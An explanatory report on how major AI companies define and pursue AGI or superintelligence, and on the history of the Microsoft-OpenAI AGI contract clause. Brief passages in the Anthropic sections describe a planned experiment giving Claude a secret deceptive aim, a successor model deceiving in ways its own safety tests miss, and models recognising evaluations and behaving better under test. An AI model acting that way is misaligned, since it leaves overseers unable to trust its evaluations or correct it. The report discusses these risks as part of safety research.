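In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies to declare their own AGI milestones. He proposed economic growth of 10% a year as the real test. The world economy has lately grown at around 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, and at 10% it would double in a little over seven. No AI model has come close to causing that, so the test allowed Nadella to spend heavily on AI while dismissing talk of AGI. He also had a commercial reason to resist early declarations, because Microsoft's rights under its contract with OpenAI depended on when AGI arrived.

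That contract also restricted what Microsoft could build. Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI products. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) explains that the OpenAI deal set clear limits on his work. After the two companies revised the deal, he announced his own superintelligence team.

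In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay of 6 November on Microsoft's website, Suleyman (2025) wrote that the team would build "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always serves people, stays under human control and has limits on how far it can act alone. He rejected "narratives about a race to AGI" and wrote that the AI should support and expand human roles instead of taking them away. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". Albergotti took the plan to mean that Microsoft would accept less capable AI in return for more control.

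Suleyman starts from the usual sense of superintelligence but then says that Microsoft's systems will tend to specialise, so part of what he describes isn't superintelligence in that sense. In his best example, Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of a set of very hard published cases, while doctors managed about 20%. The doctors worked without colleagues or reference books, which makes the gap look larger than it would be in a hospital. Even taken at face value, the result shows a system that is excellent at diagnosis but needn't be able to write a contract or run a shop. Microsoft could build several such systems and call each one a superintelligence without ever attempting AGI.

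Suleyman's other examples are an AI companion for everyone and plentiful clean energy. The companion fits the specialised approach badly, because he wants it to teach, organise, advise and get things done, and doing all of that well would need fairly general intelligence.

Suleyman admitted in the essay that nobody he had met, including AI developers and safety researchers, had a reassuring answer to how people could control systems that keep getting smarter than them. A company trying only to impress investors would probably have left that out. He also mentioned "immense competitive pressure" and the danger that less safe systems would develop faster, so he knew that Microsoft might find it hard to keep to its own limits.

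In February 2026 Suleyman told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the tasks in office work within 12 to 18 months. Some headlines overstated this as "all white-collar work". A firm could automate most of a lawyer's present tasks and still keep the lawyer to do other work. But the forecast is in tension with the earlier essay's promise to protect human roles, and it covered AI in general, without exempting Microsoft's.

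The two men also differ in how they use the 10% figure, which Nadella treated as a standard that AI had yet to meet and Suleyman's essay presents as a benefit that AI will help to deliver. By June 2026 Microsoft was presenting its own frontier models, after a further change to its agreement with OpenAI left it free to compete with OpenAI directly, according to HotHardware. Microsoft has therefore gone from funding OpenAI's attempt at AGI to making powerful general models itself, though its chief executive still declines to treat AGI as an end point.

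### Amazon

Amazon has a unit named after AGI but has said less than the others about wanting to build it. In 2023 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, chose Rohit Prasad, the chief scientist behind the voice assistant Alexa, to lead a central team building large AI models. That team became Amazon's AGI organisation. In December 2024 the company opened an AGI laboratory in San Francisco under David Luan, a co-founder of the start-up Adept. The laboratory's first job was to build agents that could use a web browser and other software as a person does. Luan's working definition of AGI was a model that could help a person do anything they wanted to do on a computer. This definition is fairly modest because it leaves out physical work and describes the model as helping a person.

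A year later Jassy told staff in a published message that Prasad was leaving and that Peter DeSantis, a longtime leader of Amazon's cloud business, would run a larger group combining the AGI team with Amazon's chip designers and quantum computing researchers. Jassy justified the change by pointing to the future products these technologies would support. He did not set a deadline for AGI or make it the company's mission. Under the new arrangement, AI models are one part of a computing business, alongside the chips that run them.

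Amazon's communications with shareholders have a similar emphasis. Jassy argued in his April 2025 letter that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, would reinvent almost every customer experience, and that Amazon had to spend early on chips and data centres to take part. That case for spending doesn't depend on AGI. Amazon can make money by renting out computers and selling access to many companies' models, whether its customers are trying to build a general intelligence or improve how they handle returns. Jassy has been franker about staff, writing in June 2025 that he expected AI to reduce Amazon's corporate workforce.

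The AGI label might mean that some of Amazon's researchers sincerely have that goal. Amazon might also use the label to attract such researchers, who can choose among several employers. Without a fuller statement from Jassy, a department's name is weak evidence of what the whole company is trying to do.

### SoftBank, Alibaba and Apple

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group and one of OpenAI's largest backers, goes further than any of the American companies above. In June 2024 its founder, Masayoshi Son, told shareholders that he had been born to bring about artificial superintelligence. At the White House in January 2025, announcing the Stargate data-centre project with OpenAI and Oracle, he said that AGI was coming "very, very soon" but wasn't the goal, because superintelligence would follow. He promised that superintelligence would solve problems people had never imagined solving.

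Hanna and Bender open their case against the idea of AGI with Son's words. They argue that promises of abundance help executives raise money and avoid accountability. Son fits their argument because SoftBank makes its money largely by investing in other companies and has much to gain if other investors share his excitement. But he has also put tens of billions of dollars of SoftBank's money into OpenAI, and he would be unlikely to do that if he privately thought the idea was nonsense. The vagueness of his claim casts more doubt on whether he knows what he is buying than on his sincerity.

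Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer and cloud company, has named both AGI and superintelligence as goals. On an earnings call in February 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts that the company's first aim in AI was to pursue AGI. He said AGI could influence or even replace about half of what makes up the world's economic output, a much blunter description of the potential gains than American executives usually give investors. At Alibaba's cloud conference that September, Wu called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. He said AI would first learn from people, then assist them by acting on its own, and finally improve itself until it surpassed them. He expected the last stage to produce new medicines, materials and sources of energy.

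Apple sells AI without making AGI or superintelligence its aim. Pichai told Big Technology that Apple licenses Gemini models from Google, adapts them and builds them into its assistant, Siri. Apple can therefore use a frontier model while Google bears most of the cost and risk of developing it. Apple would have lost little by waiting if any company could rent AGI, but it would depend on a competitor if AGI developers kept their best systems for themselves.

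### What the companies tell investors

In the annual reports they filed in 2025, the four large American companies state older missions, none of which is to build AGI. Alphabet's is still to organise the world's information, Microsoft's is to empower every person and organisation, Meta's is to build the future of human connection, and Amazon's is to be the most customer-centric company on Earth. But an annual report mainly describes a company's existing business, and the company's lawyers have good reasons to keep uncertain ambitions out of it.

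Earnings calls vary more in how much they cover these goals. Zuckerberg and Wu both named their goals on one, but Alphabet's call in October 2026 was mostly about products that already bring in money. Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that Pichai told investors AI features were producing the fastest growth in Google searches in five years. Cloud revenue had more than doubled to $30.7 billion. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) counted 35 mentions of "TPU Systems", the computers Google builds around its own AI chips, but gave no count for AGI. Executives did raise one ambitious idea, saying that recursive self-improvement would quickly make the company's AI better.

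Alphabet's shares fell sharply after the call. Search advertising had grown 12%, while Wall Street had expected 15%. That same month, Hassabis had told a magazine that human-level AI was two to three years away. Shareholders who believed him might have cared less about one quarter's advertising, but many investors apparently cared a great deal. Executives answer the questions investors ask, so how often a company mentions AGI on a call depends partly on what its investors care about.

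The companies differ more over who will benefit than over how capable the AI will be. Meta speaks of individuals, whom it reaches through apps and glasses, and Amazon speaks of customers. *Pathways to AGI* calls such definitions "political instruments" because each company's wording emphasises the abilities that suit its business. It also notes that Microsoft treats AGI as a step towards something else, which fits Nadella's reluctance to declare that it has been achieved. The table gives the strongest document for each company, favouring statements to staff or investors where they are clear enough.

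| Company | Term used | Strongest document | Date | Stated beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | AGI | Staff memos by Pichai and Hassabis | 5 August 2026 | Humanity, especially through science and health |
| Meta | Personal superintelligence | Zuckerberg's public letter and earnings call | 30 July 2025 | Individuals, each pursuing their own goals |
| Microsoft | Humanist superintelligence | Essay by Suleyman | 6 November 2025 | People in general, who stay in control |
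| Amazon | AGI, as the name of a unit | Jassy's message to staff | December 2025 | Customers |
| SoftBank | Artificial superintelligence | Son's speech to shareholders | June 2024 | Humanity |
| Alibaba | AGI, then artificial superintelligence | Wu's remarks on an earnings call, extended in a speech | February and September 2025 | Society, through medicine, materials and energy |
| Apple | Neither term as a goal | None | None | None stated for AGI |

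## What OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX say they are building

OpenAI and Anthropic have no other major business, such as a search engine or an online shop, so their aims for AI describe nearly the whole company. SpaceX, by contrast, had rockets and satellites long before it had a chatbot.

### OpenAI

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was a nonprofit research laboratory. The Charter defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work, as quoted earlier. It said OpenAI would try to build AGI directly, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped somebody else to build it. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five new principles for the company: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The mission was still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

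Journalists noticed that the term "AGI" had nearly disappeared from Altman's document. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* counts 12 uses in the Charter, and the usual count for Altman's document is two. Both counts are right, and the term's frequency fell even more sharply than its count because the new document is more than twice as long. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the change as less discussion of AGI and more of power.

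That describes the document fairly, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI has dropped the goal. Altman also wrote that OpenAI wanted to put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible, and warned against a few companies controlling superintelligence. Neither phrase adds to the count. Six weeks later, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, used "AGI" six times in a shorter-term plan for the company, *Built for broad benefit* (2026).

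| | Charter, 2018 | Principles, April 2026 | Plan, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of "AGI" | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Defines AGI? | Yes, by economically valuable work | No | No |
| OpenAI's own task | Build AGI, or help others to | Put general AI in as many hands as possible | Automate AI research, speed up the economy, give everyone a personal AGI |
| If AGI is close and safety is not solved | Stop competing with a safer project that is ahead | Work with governments and other developers for a time | Support an international body that could slow development |

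The two newer documents contain no definition of AGI, and OpenAI has not always used the Charter's. Its web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". A system that needed a person to direct every step might meet that description if it answered any question better than an expert, but it would not meet the Charter's definition, which requires systems to be highly autonomous.

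The bigger change is the loss of OpenAI's promise, made in the Charter, to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would vary by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited this clause as part of a structure meant to give OpenAI the right incentives.

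OpenAI could easily have escaped the promise, because it would have judged for itself whether a rival was safe enough and whether that rival was ahead. Hassabis's October 2026 forecast that AGI is two to three years away nearly meets the promise's condition, but OpenAI could answer that Google doesn't qualify or that OpenAI is just as near. The promise would also have been unlikely to apply in a tight race, when racing is most dangerous, because nobody is clearly ahead. OpenAI would have found it easiest to keep when it was losing anyway.

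Still, this was the one passage in the Charter where OpenAI named the circumstances in which it would give up something valuable. The closest statement in Altman's principles is that he expects OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on safety problems before going further. OpenAI could do that and then continue competing. Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's operating principles change, but he did not mention the old promise or explain its absence. One likely reason for dropping it is that OpenAI has agreed to rent hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computers and would probably still owe much of that money if it stopped competing.

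OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, so it hadn't formally withdrawn the promise either. It can therefore cite whichever document suits the occasion.

OpenAI cites its AGI mission when it addresses officials. OpenAI (2026) put the mission in the first sentence of a public policy agenda dated 3 June. The same agenda asked Congress to have a federal testing centre prioritise monitoring progress towards recursive self-improvement, which suggests that OpenAI takes the possibility seriously. But OpenAI also wanted the new federal law to override state laws on the same risks, so the request was part of a package with commercial benefits.

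Five days later, Altman and Pachocki put an automated AI researcher first among OpenAI's three main goals. They meant a system that speeds up research and gradually takes over more of it, while people can still steer it and hold it to account. They argue that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, is itself hard research, so people will need AI's help to solve it in time. They also expect that within a few years, AI's work on AI will determine how fast the whole field moves. That expectation would give OpenAI a strong commercial reason to build the automated researcher even if alignment didn't require AI's help.

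Unusually, OpenAI has set dates for this goal. In October 2025 Altman announced that the company wanted an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, adding that it might fail completely at these goals. The September date has passed. A model that often finishes a day's programming unaided probably does as much as a good intern, so OpenAI has a reasonable case that it met the first target. But Altman gave no test for what counts as an intern, so a critic could conclude the opposite from the same model.

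The June plan has the same March 2028 date but a weaker outcome. Altman and Pachocki wrote that by then OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems working alongside its own researchers. If AI did 30% of the work that month and people did the rest, the June forecast would arguably be right, but OpenAI would miss its October target.

The third goal, a personal AGI for everyone on Earth, is close to what Zuckerberg calls personal superintelligence. Altman and Pachocki wrote that "entirely automating everything" would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing. But under the Charter's definition, a personal AGI would outperform its owner at most paid work. A translator could use hers to take on ten times as many clients, but each client would also have one and might not need a translator.

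### Anthropic

All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes their starting argument that a company can't lead on safety through theory alone and has to build advanced models itself. In 2023, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger was planning an experiment that illustrates this reasoning. He wanted to make a version of Claude with a secret aim, using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and then see whether ordinary training would remove the deception. The experiment requires a model capable of deception. This is a good argument for having such a model. Sales of a model pay for the research, but it is less clear that the argument otherwise requires selling one to millions of people.

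In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei described "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at once. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. That period has now arrived, and current models come close in mathematics and programming. Whether they come close in "most relevant fields" is hard to settle, as with the other definitions, but Amodei's is specific enough for someone to argue that he was too optimistic.

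The legal purpose in Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus does not specify how capable its AI must be. "Advanced AI" for humanity's benefit could describe today's Claude, a less capable model, or a superintelligence. The business plan is more informative. thezvi, who read the filing closely, concluded that the core of the plan is "closing the loop", another name for recursive self-improvement. On this reading, Anthropic argues that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this.

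In this loop, Claude might write the code for a new model, run the training experiments and help test the result. The new model would be a better programmer, so it would do the same job faster for the model after that. Human researchers would check each round, but they would have less time and more to check than in the round before.

In the same document, Anthropic warned that a model could pass its flaws to later models in ways that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them, CBS News reported. For example, Claude might write safety tests that miss one kind of deception. A successor that deceives in that way could pass the tests and then write the next set. Anthropic doesn't think AI can yet improve itself without people, but earlier in 2026 it warned that this might happen before anyone was ready.

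Anthropic therefore thinks that the activity it treats as necessary for its survival could also make its models unsafe. Its lawyers would probably have insisted on the warning anyway. The plan to close the loop is better evidence of what Anthropic is trying to build, because it is harder to explain as legal caution.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, and reporters had seen a version by late September. Wang and Soni (2026) write in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that few companies, if any, had ever told investors that their product might cause human extinction. Risks took up about 80 of the draft's 261 main pages, while the description of the business took up 48. SpaceX had spent about 38 of 277 pages on risks. Page counts mostly reflect how careful the lawyers were. It is more telling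 that Anthropic wrote that developing "highly advanced models" and finding more uses for them, which is its growth plan, could itself increase the risk of harm.

In the draft, Anthropic argued that AI could reshape the world economy more deeply than industrialisation, electricity and the internet had, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. In the public version, it expected economic disruption "greater in magnitude" than earlier technologies had caused and committed $200 million to working with governments on it, Hindustan Times reported. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wanted investors' money for a race towards greater autonomy, even though it admitted that safety might not keep up.

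The growth plan also depends on frequent releases. Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. In September Amodei published an essay calling for AI developers to slow down, and ten days later Anthropic released a new Opus model. The timing looks bad but proves little, since the model must have been nearly finished when the essay came out, and a call for the whole industry to slow down doesn't oblige one company to go first. The statement to investors is a stronger reason to doubt that Anthropic, a listed company since 19 November, would slow down alone, because it implies that slower releases would mean lower revenue.

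### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX's mission, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to settle people on other planets, find out what the universe is really like, and "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". The first goal comes from the rocket company. The second was xAI's entire stated goal when Musk launched it in July 2023. He said then that xAI would try to build a good AGI whose purpose was to understand the universe.

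The glossary in SpaceX's prospectus does not define AGI, though it covers "frontier model", Moore's Law and, through Grok, "truth-seeking" systems. SpaceX describes Grok as a truth-seeking AI and defines truth-seeking as the "relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality". This is an aim for how an AI should reason. It does not specify how capable the AI has to be, so a modest research assistant could satisfy it.

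SpaceX's spending gives a better idea of its priorities than its stated mission, which mentions other planets. In the first quarter of 2026, AI took $7.7 billion, or 76% of the company's capital expenditure, and rockets and satellites took the rest. AI brought in $818 million, or 17% of revenue. It also accounts for 93% of the market that SpaceX says it could address, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026).

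SpaceX's plans for those computers are fairly conventional, apart from their location. *Summary of SpaceX IPO Prospectus Full Text*, a translation by Rubble Villager (2026), lists the ways SpaceX expects its AI business to grow. It wants to earn more from consumers and the social network X, win more business and government customers, build more data centres, design its own chips and offer people some form of digital augmentation. It also intends to put data centres in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant, and expects to begin as early as 2028. Most of this could succeed with AI well short of AGI. SpaceX argues that whoever can add computing power fastest will lead in AI, so it can treat building data centres as its AI strategy.

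In the summary at the front of its prospectus, SpaceX also treats existential risk very differently from Anthropic in its filing. SpaceX warns that humanity, living on a single planet, could go extinct as the dinosaurs did, and offers its technology as protection. It describes AI mainly as a way to speed up the mission, provided there is enough electricity. Musk has warned for years that AI might destroy humanity, so this emphasis probably reflects what SpaceX was selling more than what he believes.

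### Macrohard

Macrohard, whose name is a joke about Microsoft, is the most literal attempt by any of these companies to have AI do the work of a whole business. Musk announced it in August 2025 as a "purely AI software company". He reasoned that companies like Microsoft don't manufacture physical products themselves, so it should be possible to simulate them entirely with AI.

In March 2026 Musk presented Macrohard again, this time as a joint project with Tesla, his car company. He also called it Digital Optimus, after Tesla's humanoid robot. Gupta, in *'Funny reference to Microsoft': Elon Musk debuts Macrohard to emulate entire companies*, quotes his explanation of how it would work. Grok would act as a navigator and determine what to do, while a Tesla system would process the last five seconds of video from the computer screen and operate the keyboard and mouse.

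Suppose a customer reports that a spreadsheet program crashes whenever it prints. Grok might plan to open the code, look for the fault and try a repair. The Tesla system would do the clicking and typing, then monitor the screen so that Grok could choose the next step. Because it uses a computer the way a person does, it could in principle work with any program people use, including old ones that can't be controlled any other way. Musk planned to run the Tesla part on the company's cheap in-house chip and the Grok part on more expensive Nvidia hardware, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk Unveils Joint Tesla–xAI Project ‘Macrohard’, Eyes Software Disruption*.

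Musk's "in principle" is a large qualification, because running a company involves more than operating its computers. Microsoft also decides which products to make, persuades cautious customers to trust them and answers in court when they fail. AI could draft all of those decisions, but somebody would still have to own the business and be liable for it.

In its prospectus, SpaceX uses the name Macrohard for two rather different products. The glossary entry states that Macrohard will "augment human operation of computers" and also "create a fully AI-operated software company". The first could be a tool for office workers, while the second would be a company run without them. SpaceX may intend to start with one and move to the other, but an investor couldn't tell from those words which would bring in the revenue.

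An investor also could not tell who would receive it. SpaceX disclosed that Macrohard was in the "very early stages" and that it and Tesla had not settled the financial terms, the intellectual property rights or how long they would work together. Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026) points out that it was unclear whether Macrohard was a SpaceX product, a Tesla product or a joint venture. Electrek also suspects that Musk needed impressive stories for the share sale. That suspicion fits Terafab, a chip factory that Musk announced two months before the filing, better than Macrohard. xAI had applied for the Macrohard trademark in August 2025, about six months before SpaceX bought the company, so the share sale can explain why the project was prominent but not why it existed.

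By December 2026, Musk had given a live demonstration of "Groktimus", which combines Grok with Tesla's vision technology to control a computer in real time. In the demonstration, it played a video game. *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026) reported that foreign media wanted the technology verified and connected the event with talk of a merger between Tesla and SpaceX. Playing a game from the screen is a real test of fast computer control, but it doesn't test most of what makes running a software company difficult, which is the lack of fixed rules and a score.

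### Filings compared with posts and interviews

Anthropic's account of how safety relates to profit changed when it addressed investors. In December 2025 Amodei told Fortune that commercial success followed from building safe AI, because businesses want models they can understand and control, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Anthropic still said in its draft prospectus that it believed "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI. But Wang and Soni found that it also called the returns on its safety spending unclear, and told investors that safety had to compete with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds.

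Both claims can be true. A bank might well prefer a model that follows instructions but care little about research into whether a model five years from now would deceive its makers. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to do that kind of safety research, which is the kind the market has least reason to pay for. Anthropic gave no figure for safety spending in the draft, but it had said separately that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July.

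Anthropic was also more specific with investors about the limits of its tests. It wrote that models may be aware of its evaluations, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Safety researchers had discussed this problem for years, but a buyer of Anthropic's shares can now sue if the company's description of it was materially misleading.

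Anthropic's staff have been blunter than its prospectus about the likelihood of disaster. Hubinger, who planned the paperclip experiment, puts the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%. thezvi found that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, and thought Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company. If a warning includes no probability, a reader who thinks the risk is one in ten and a reader who thinks it is one in a million can both feel that the company agrees with them.

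The SpaceX filing is also more cautious than Musk's public statements. In October 2025 he said that Grok 5, an upcoming model, had a 10% and rising chance of achieving AGI, and in March 2026 he said of Macrohard that "no other company can yet do this". SpaceX told investors that it and Tesla hadn't agreed on the basic terms for Macrohard. It also disclosed that Musk "does not devote his full time and attention" to the company, and that he and his other businesses are free to compete with it.

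Legal caution explains only some of this. The safe harbour for forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings, yet SpaceX gave investors a date for data centres in orbit, which nobody has built on any useful scale. The difference may be that people can agree on whether a satellite is in orbit. If SpaceX had promised AGI by 2028, its shareholders and lawyers would first have had to agree on what AGI meant.

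## How Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI in their contracts

From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. By the end, billions of dollars a year could have shifted from one company to the other depending on the answer. Both companies had good lawyers and strong reasons to settle what the term meant, but they eventually removed it from their agreement.

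### The 2019 contract

When Microsoft made its first $1 billion investment in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for its research, according to the timeline in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). Microsoft could sell products based on what OpenAI built before AGI, but had no rights to AGI itself. OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI.

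The contract became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition, which is the same as the Charter's except that "systems" became "a highly autonomous system". If OpenAI had one model that outperformed lawyers, another that outperformed programmers, and so on until together they covered most paid work, the models might have counted as AGI under the Charter. But Microsoft could have argued that no single system met the contract's definition.

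Declaring AGI would have given OpenAI sole control of its most valuable technology, but it would also have antagonised Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers and much of its money. Microsoft would have lost access to the newest models while its own products depended on the older ones. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the columnist Matt Levine imagined the arrangement working as designed, with OpenAI building a benign superintelligence, paying its investors their capped returns and parting ways with them.

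Microsoft probably agreed to this because its executives didn't expect AGI soon. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit and found an early 2018 email in which Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, recalled seeing no "immediate breakthrough in AGI" on a visit to OpenAI. Concern about Google changed Microsoft's mind about investing. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote that he was "very, very worried" about how far ahead Google was in training models. Amy Hood, the finance chief, expected the significant revenue to come from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* likewise describes the AGI clause as a concession that was probably easy to make at the time.

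Because the board could declare AGI, its membership also mattered to Microsoft. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, reinstated him within days, and lost most of the directors who had voted to remove him. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some proposed replacements and approved others. So Microsoft, which had the most to lose from a declaration of AGI, had an informal say over who could make one. But the messages GeekWire quotes are about the candidates' temperament and don't show that Nadella was thinking about the clause.

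### The $100 billion test

In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies set a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion. The site relied on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. The agreement itself was undisclosed, so the test is known from a journalist's paraphrase rather than the wording of the clause.

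Profit is a strange way to define intelligence, because a company might earn $100 billion from a very good shopping assistant, or nothing from a brilliant artificial scientist that it gave away. The test makes more sense as a promise to repay investors. OpenAI had capped the profits that each investor could receive. *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw, 2026) lists Microsoft's caps as $20 billion on its 2019 investment, $12 billion on its 2021 investment and $60 billion on its 2023 investment. These total $92 billion, which may be most of the reported $100 billion. Under such a test, OpenAI couldn't end Microsoft's rights until it was able to pay Microsoft in full.

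The reported test still left room for dispute. It required the *ability* to generate profits, so OpenAI's board could have claimed that a new system met it before the system had earned any money. A test of actual profits would have postponed the question for years, because OpenAI has been losing money. The $60 billion cap also rose by 20% a year from January 2025, which took the total of Microsoft's caps to $104 billion that month. If the test followed the caps, the profits required for AGI rose every January for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

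Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the court that the 2023 deal had widened Microsoft's access to include AGI. That is hard to reconcile with October 2025, when OpenAI announced rights to post-AGI models as new. Molo had a reason to describe Microsoft's rights broadly, because he was arguing that the company had gained too much from a charity.

### Why the vague definition became expensive

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to reorganise so that it could raise more money and eventually sell shares to the public. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it approval rights over major decisions, and a Microsoft executive testified that these covered the reorganisation. In June 2025 The Decoder relayed a report from The Information that Microsoft was withholding its approval because it wanted the AGI clause removed. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would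 declare AGI too early. While Microsoft could threaten to block the reorganisation, OpenAI could threaten to declare AGI, a threat that a clearer definition would have weakened considerably.

Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay out to insurers after a disaster. Some early bonds had vague terms, and after a 2008 hurricane a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in a legal fight over coverage. Newer bonds tend to have triggers that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a named place. Buyers of drug companies do something similar when they promise an extra payment if the US regulator approves a drug by a certain date.

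No instrument measures whether a system is AGI. If a system could do a doctor's job better than a doctor but the law barred it from practising, nobody could observe it outperforming doctors at work.

### The expert panel, October 2025

In the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, AGI remained a trigger, but OpenAI's board no longer made the final decision on whether it had been achieved. OpenAI would still have to declare AGI, and an independent panel of experts would then verify the claim. The announcement did not name the experts, identify who would choose them or include a definition of AGI for them to apply.

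The companies also reduced what Microsoft would lose if OpenAI achieved AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. AGI would still end Microsoft's exclusive licence and Azure's position as the only cloud through which other firms could connect their software to OpenAI's models.

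OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, and those payments would also stop once the panel verified AGI. OpenAI therefore still had a strong reason to declare AGI, and Microsoft had a strong reason to hope the panel would reject the claim. A declaration would have helped Microsoft in one way, by ending a limit on how much computing power it could put into its own AGI models that used OpenAI's technology.

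According to Reuters, Altman said on a podcast late in 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people had barely noticed. If OpenAI had declared this formally and the panel had agreed, the revenue-share payments to Microsoft would have stopped. In a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the payments were continuing and that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged.

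The statement did not include that definition. It might have been the 2019 wording, the reported profit test or something else. A profit test would have needed at least some revision, because the October reorganisation had replaced Microsoft's capped profits with ordinary shares, so there was no longer a maximum profit for OpenAI's systems to reach.

### The end of the clause, April 2026

Two months after that statement, the companies dropped the AGI trigger. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap, which the companies haven't disclosed. Quartz reports that a source told CNBC the rate is still 20%. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but other companies can now get one too. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes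 mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the companies also removed the expert panel and any formal duty for OpenAI to announce AGI.

The immediate cause of the renegotiation was OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud. Microsoft thought this might break its contract with OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, again citing The Information. Quartz notes that Microsoft had reportedly considered suing OpenAI and Amazon. OpenAI's head of revenue, Denise Dresser, had told staff that the old terms made it harder to reach business customers. The new agreement lets OpenAI sell through any cloud, and Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI 20% of what it earns by selling OpenAI's models on Azure.

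OpenAI could now declare AGI tomorrow and owe Microsoft exactly as much as before.

### The same declaration under both agreements

Suppose OpenAI's revenue is $60 billion in 2027 and grows by $20 billion a year, reaching $140 billion in 2031. Suppose also that the cap is $50 billion, counted from the start of 2027, and that OpenAI declares AGI and the panel verifies it on 1 January 2028.

Under the 2025 terms, OpenAI pays Microsoft $12 billion for 2027 and nothing for later years. Under the 2026 terms, the declaration has no effect, so OpenAI pays $12 billion for 2027, $16 billion for 2028, $20 billion for 2029 and $2 billion in 2030, when it reaches the cap.

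If AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2031, OpenAI pays $100 billion over the five years under the 2025 terms and keeps paying afterward. Under the 2026 terms, it still pays $50 billion.

| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, 2027 to 2031 | AGI verified on 1 January 2028 | No AGI by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 terms | $12 billion | $100 billion |
| April 2026 terms | $50 billion | $50 billion |

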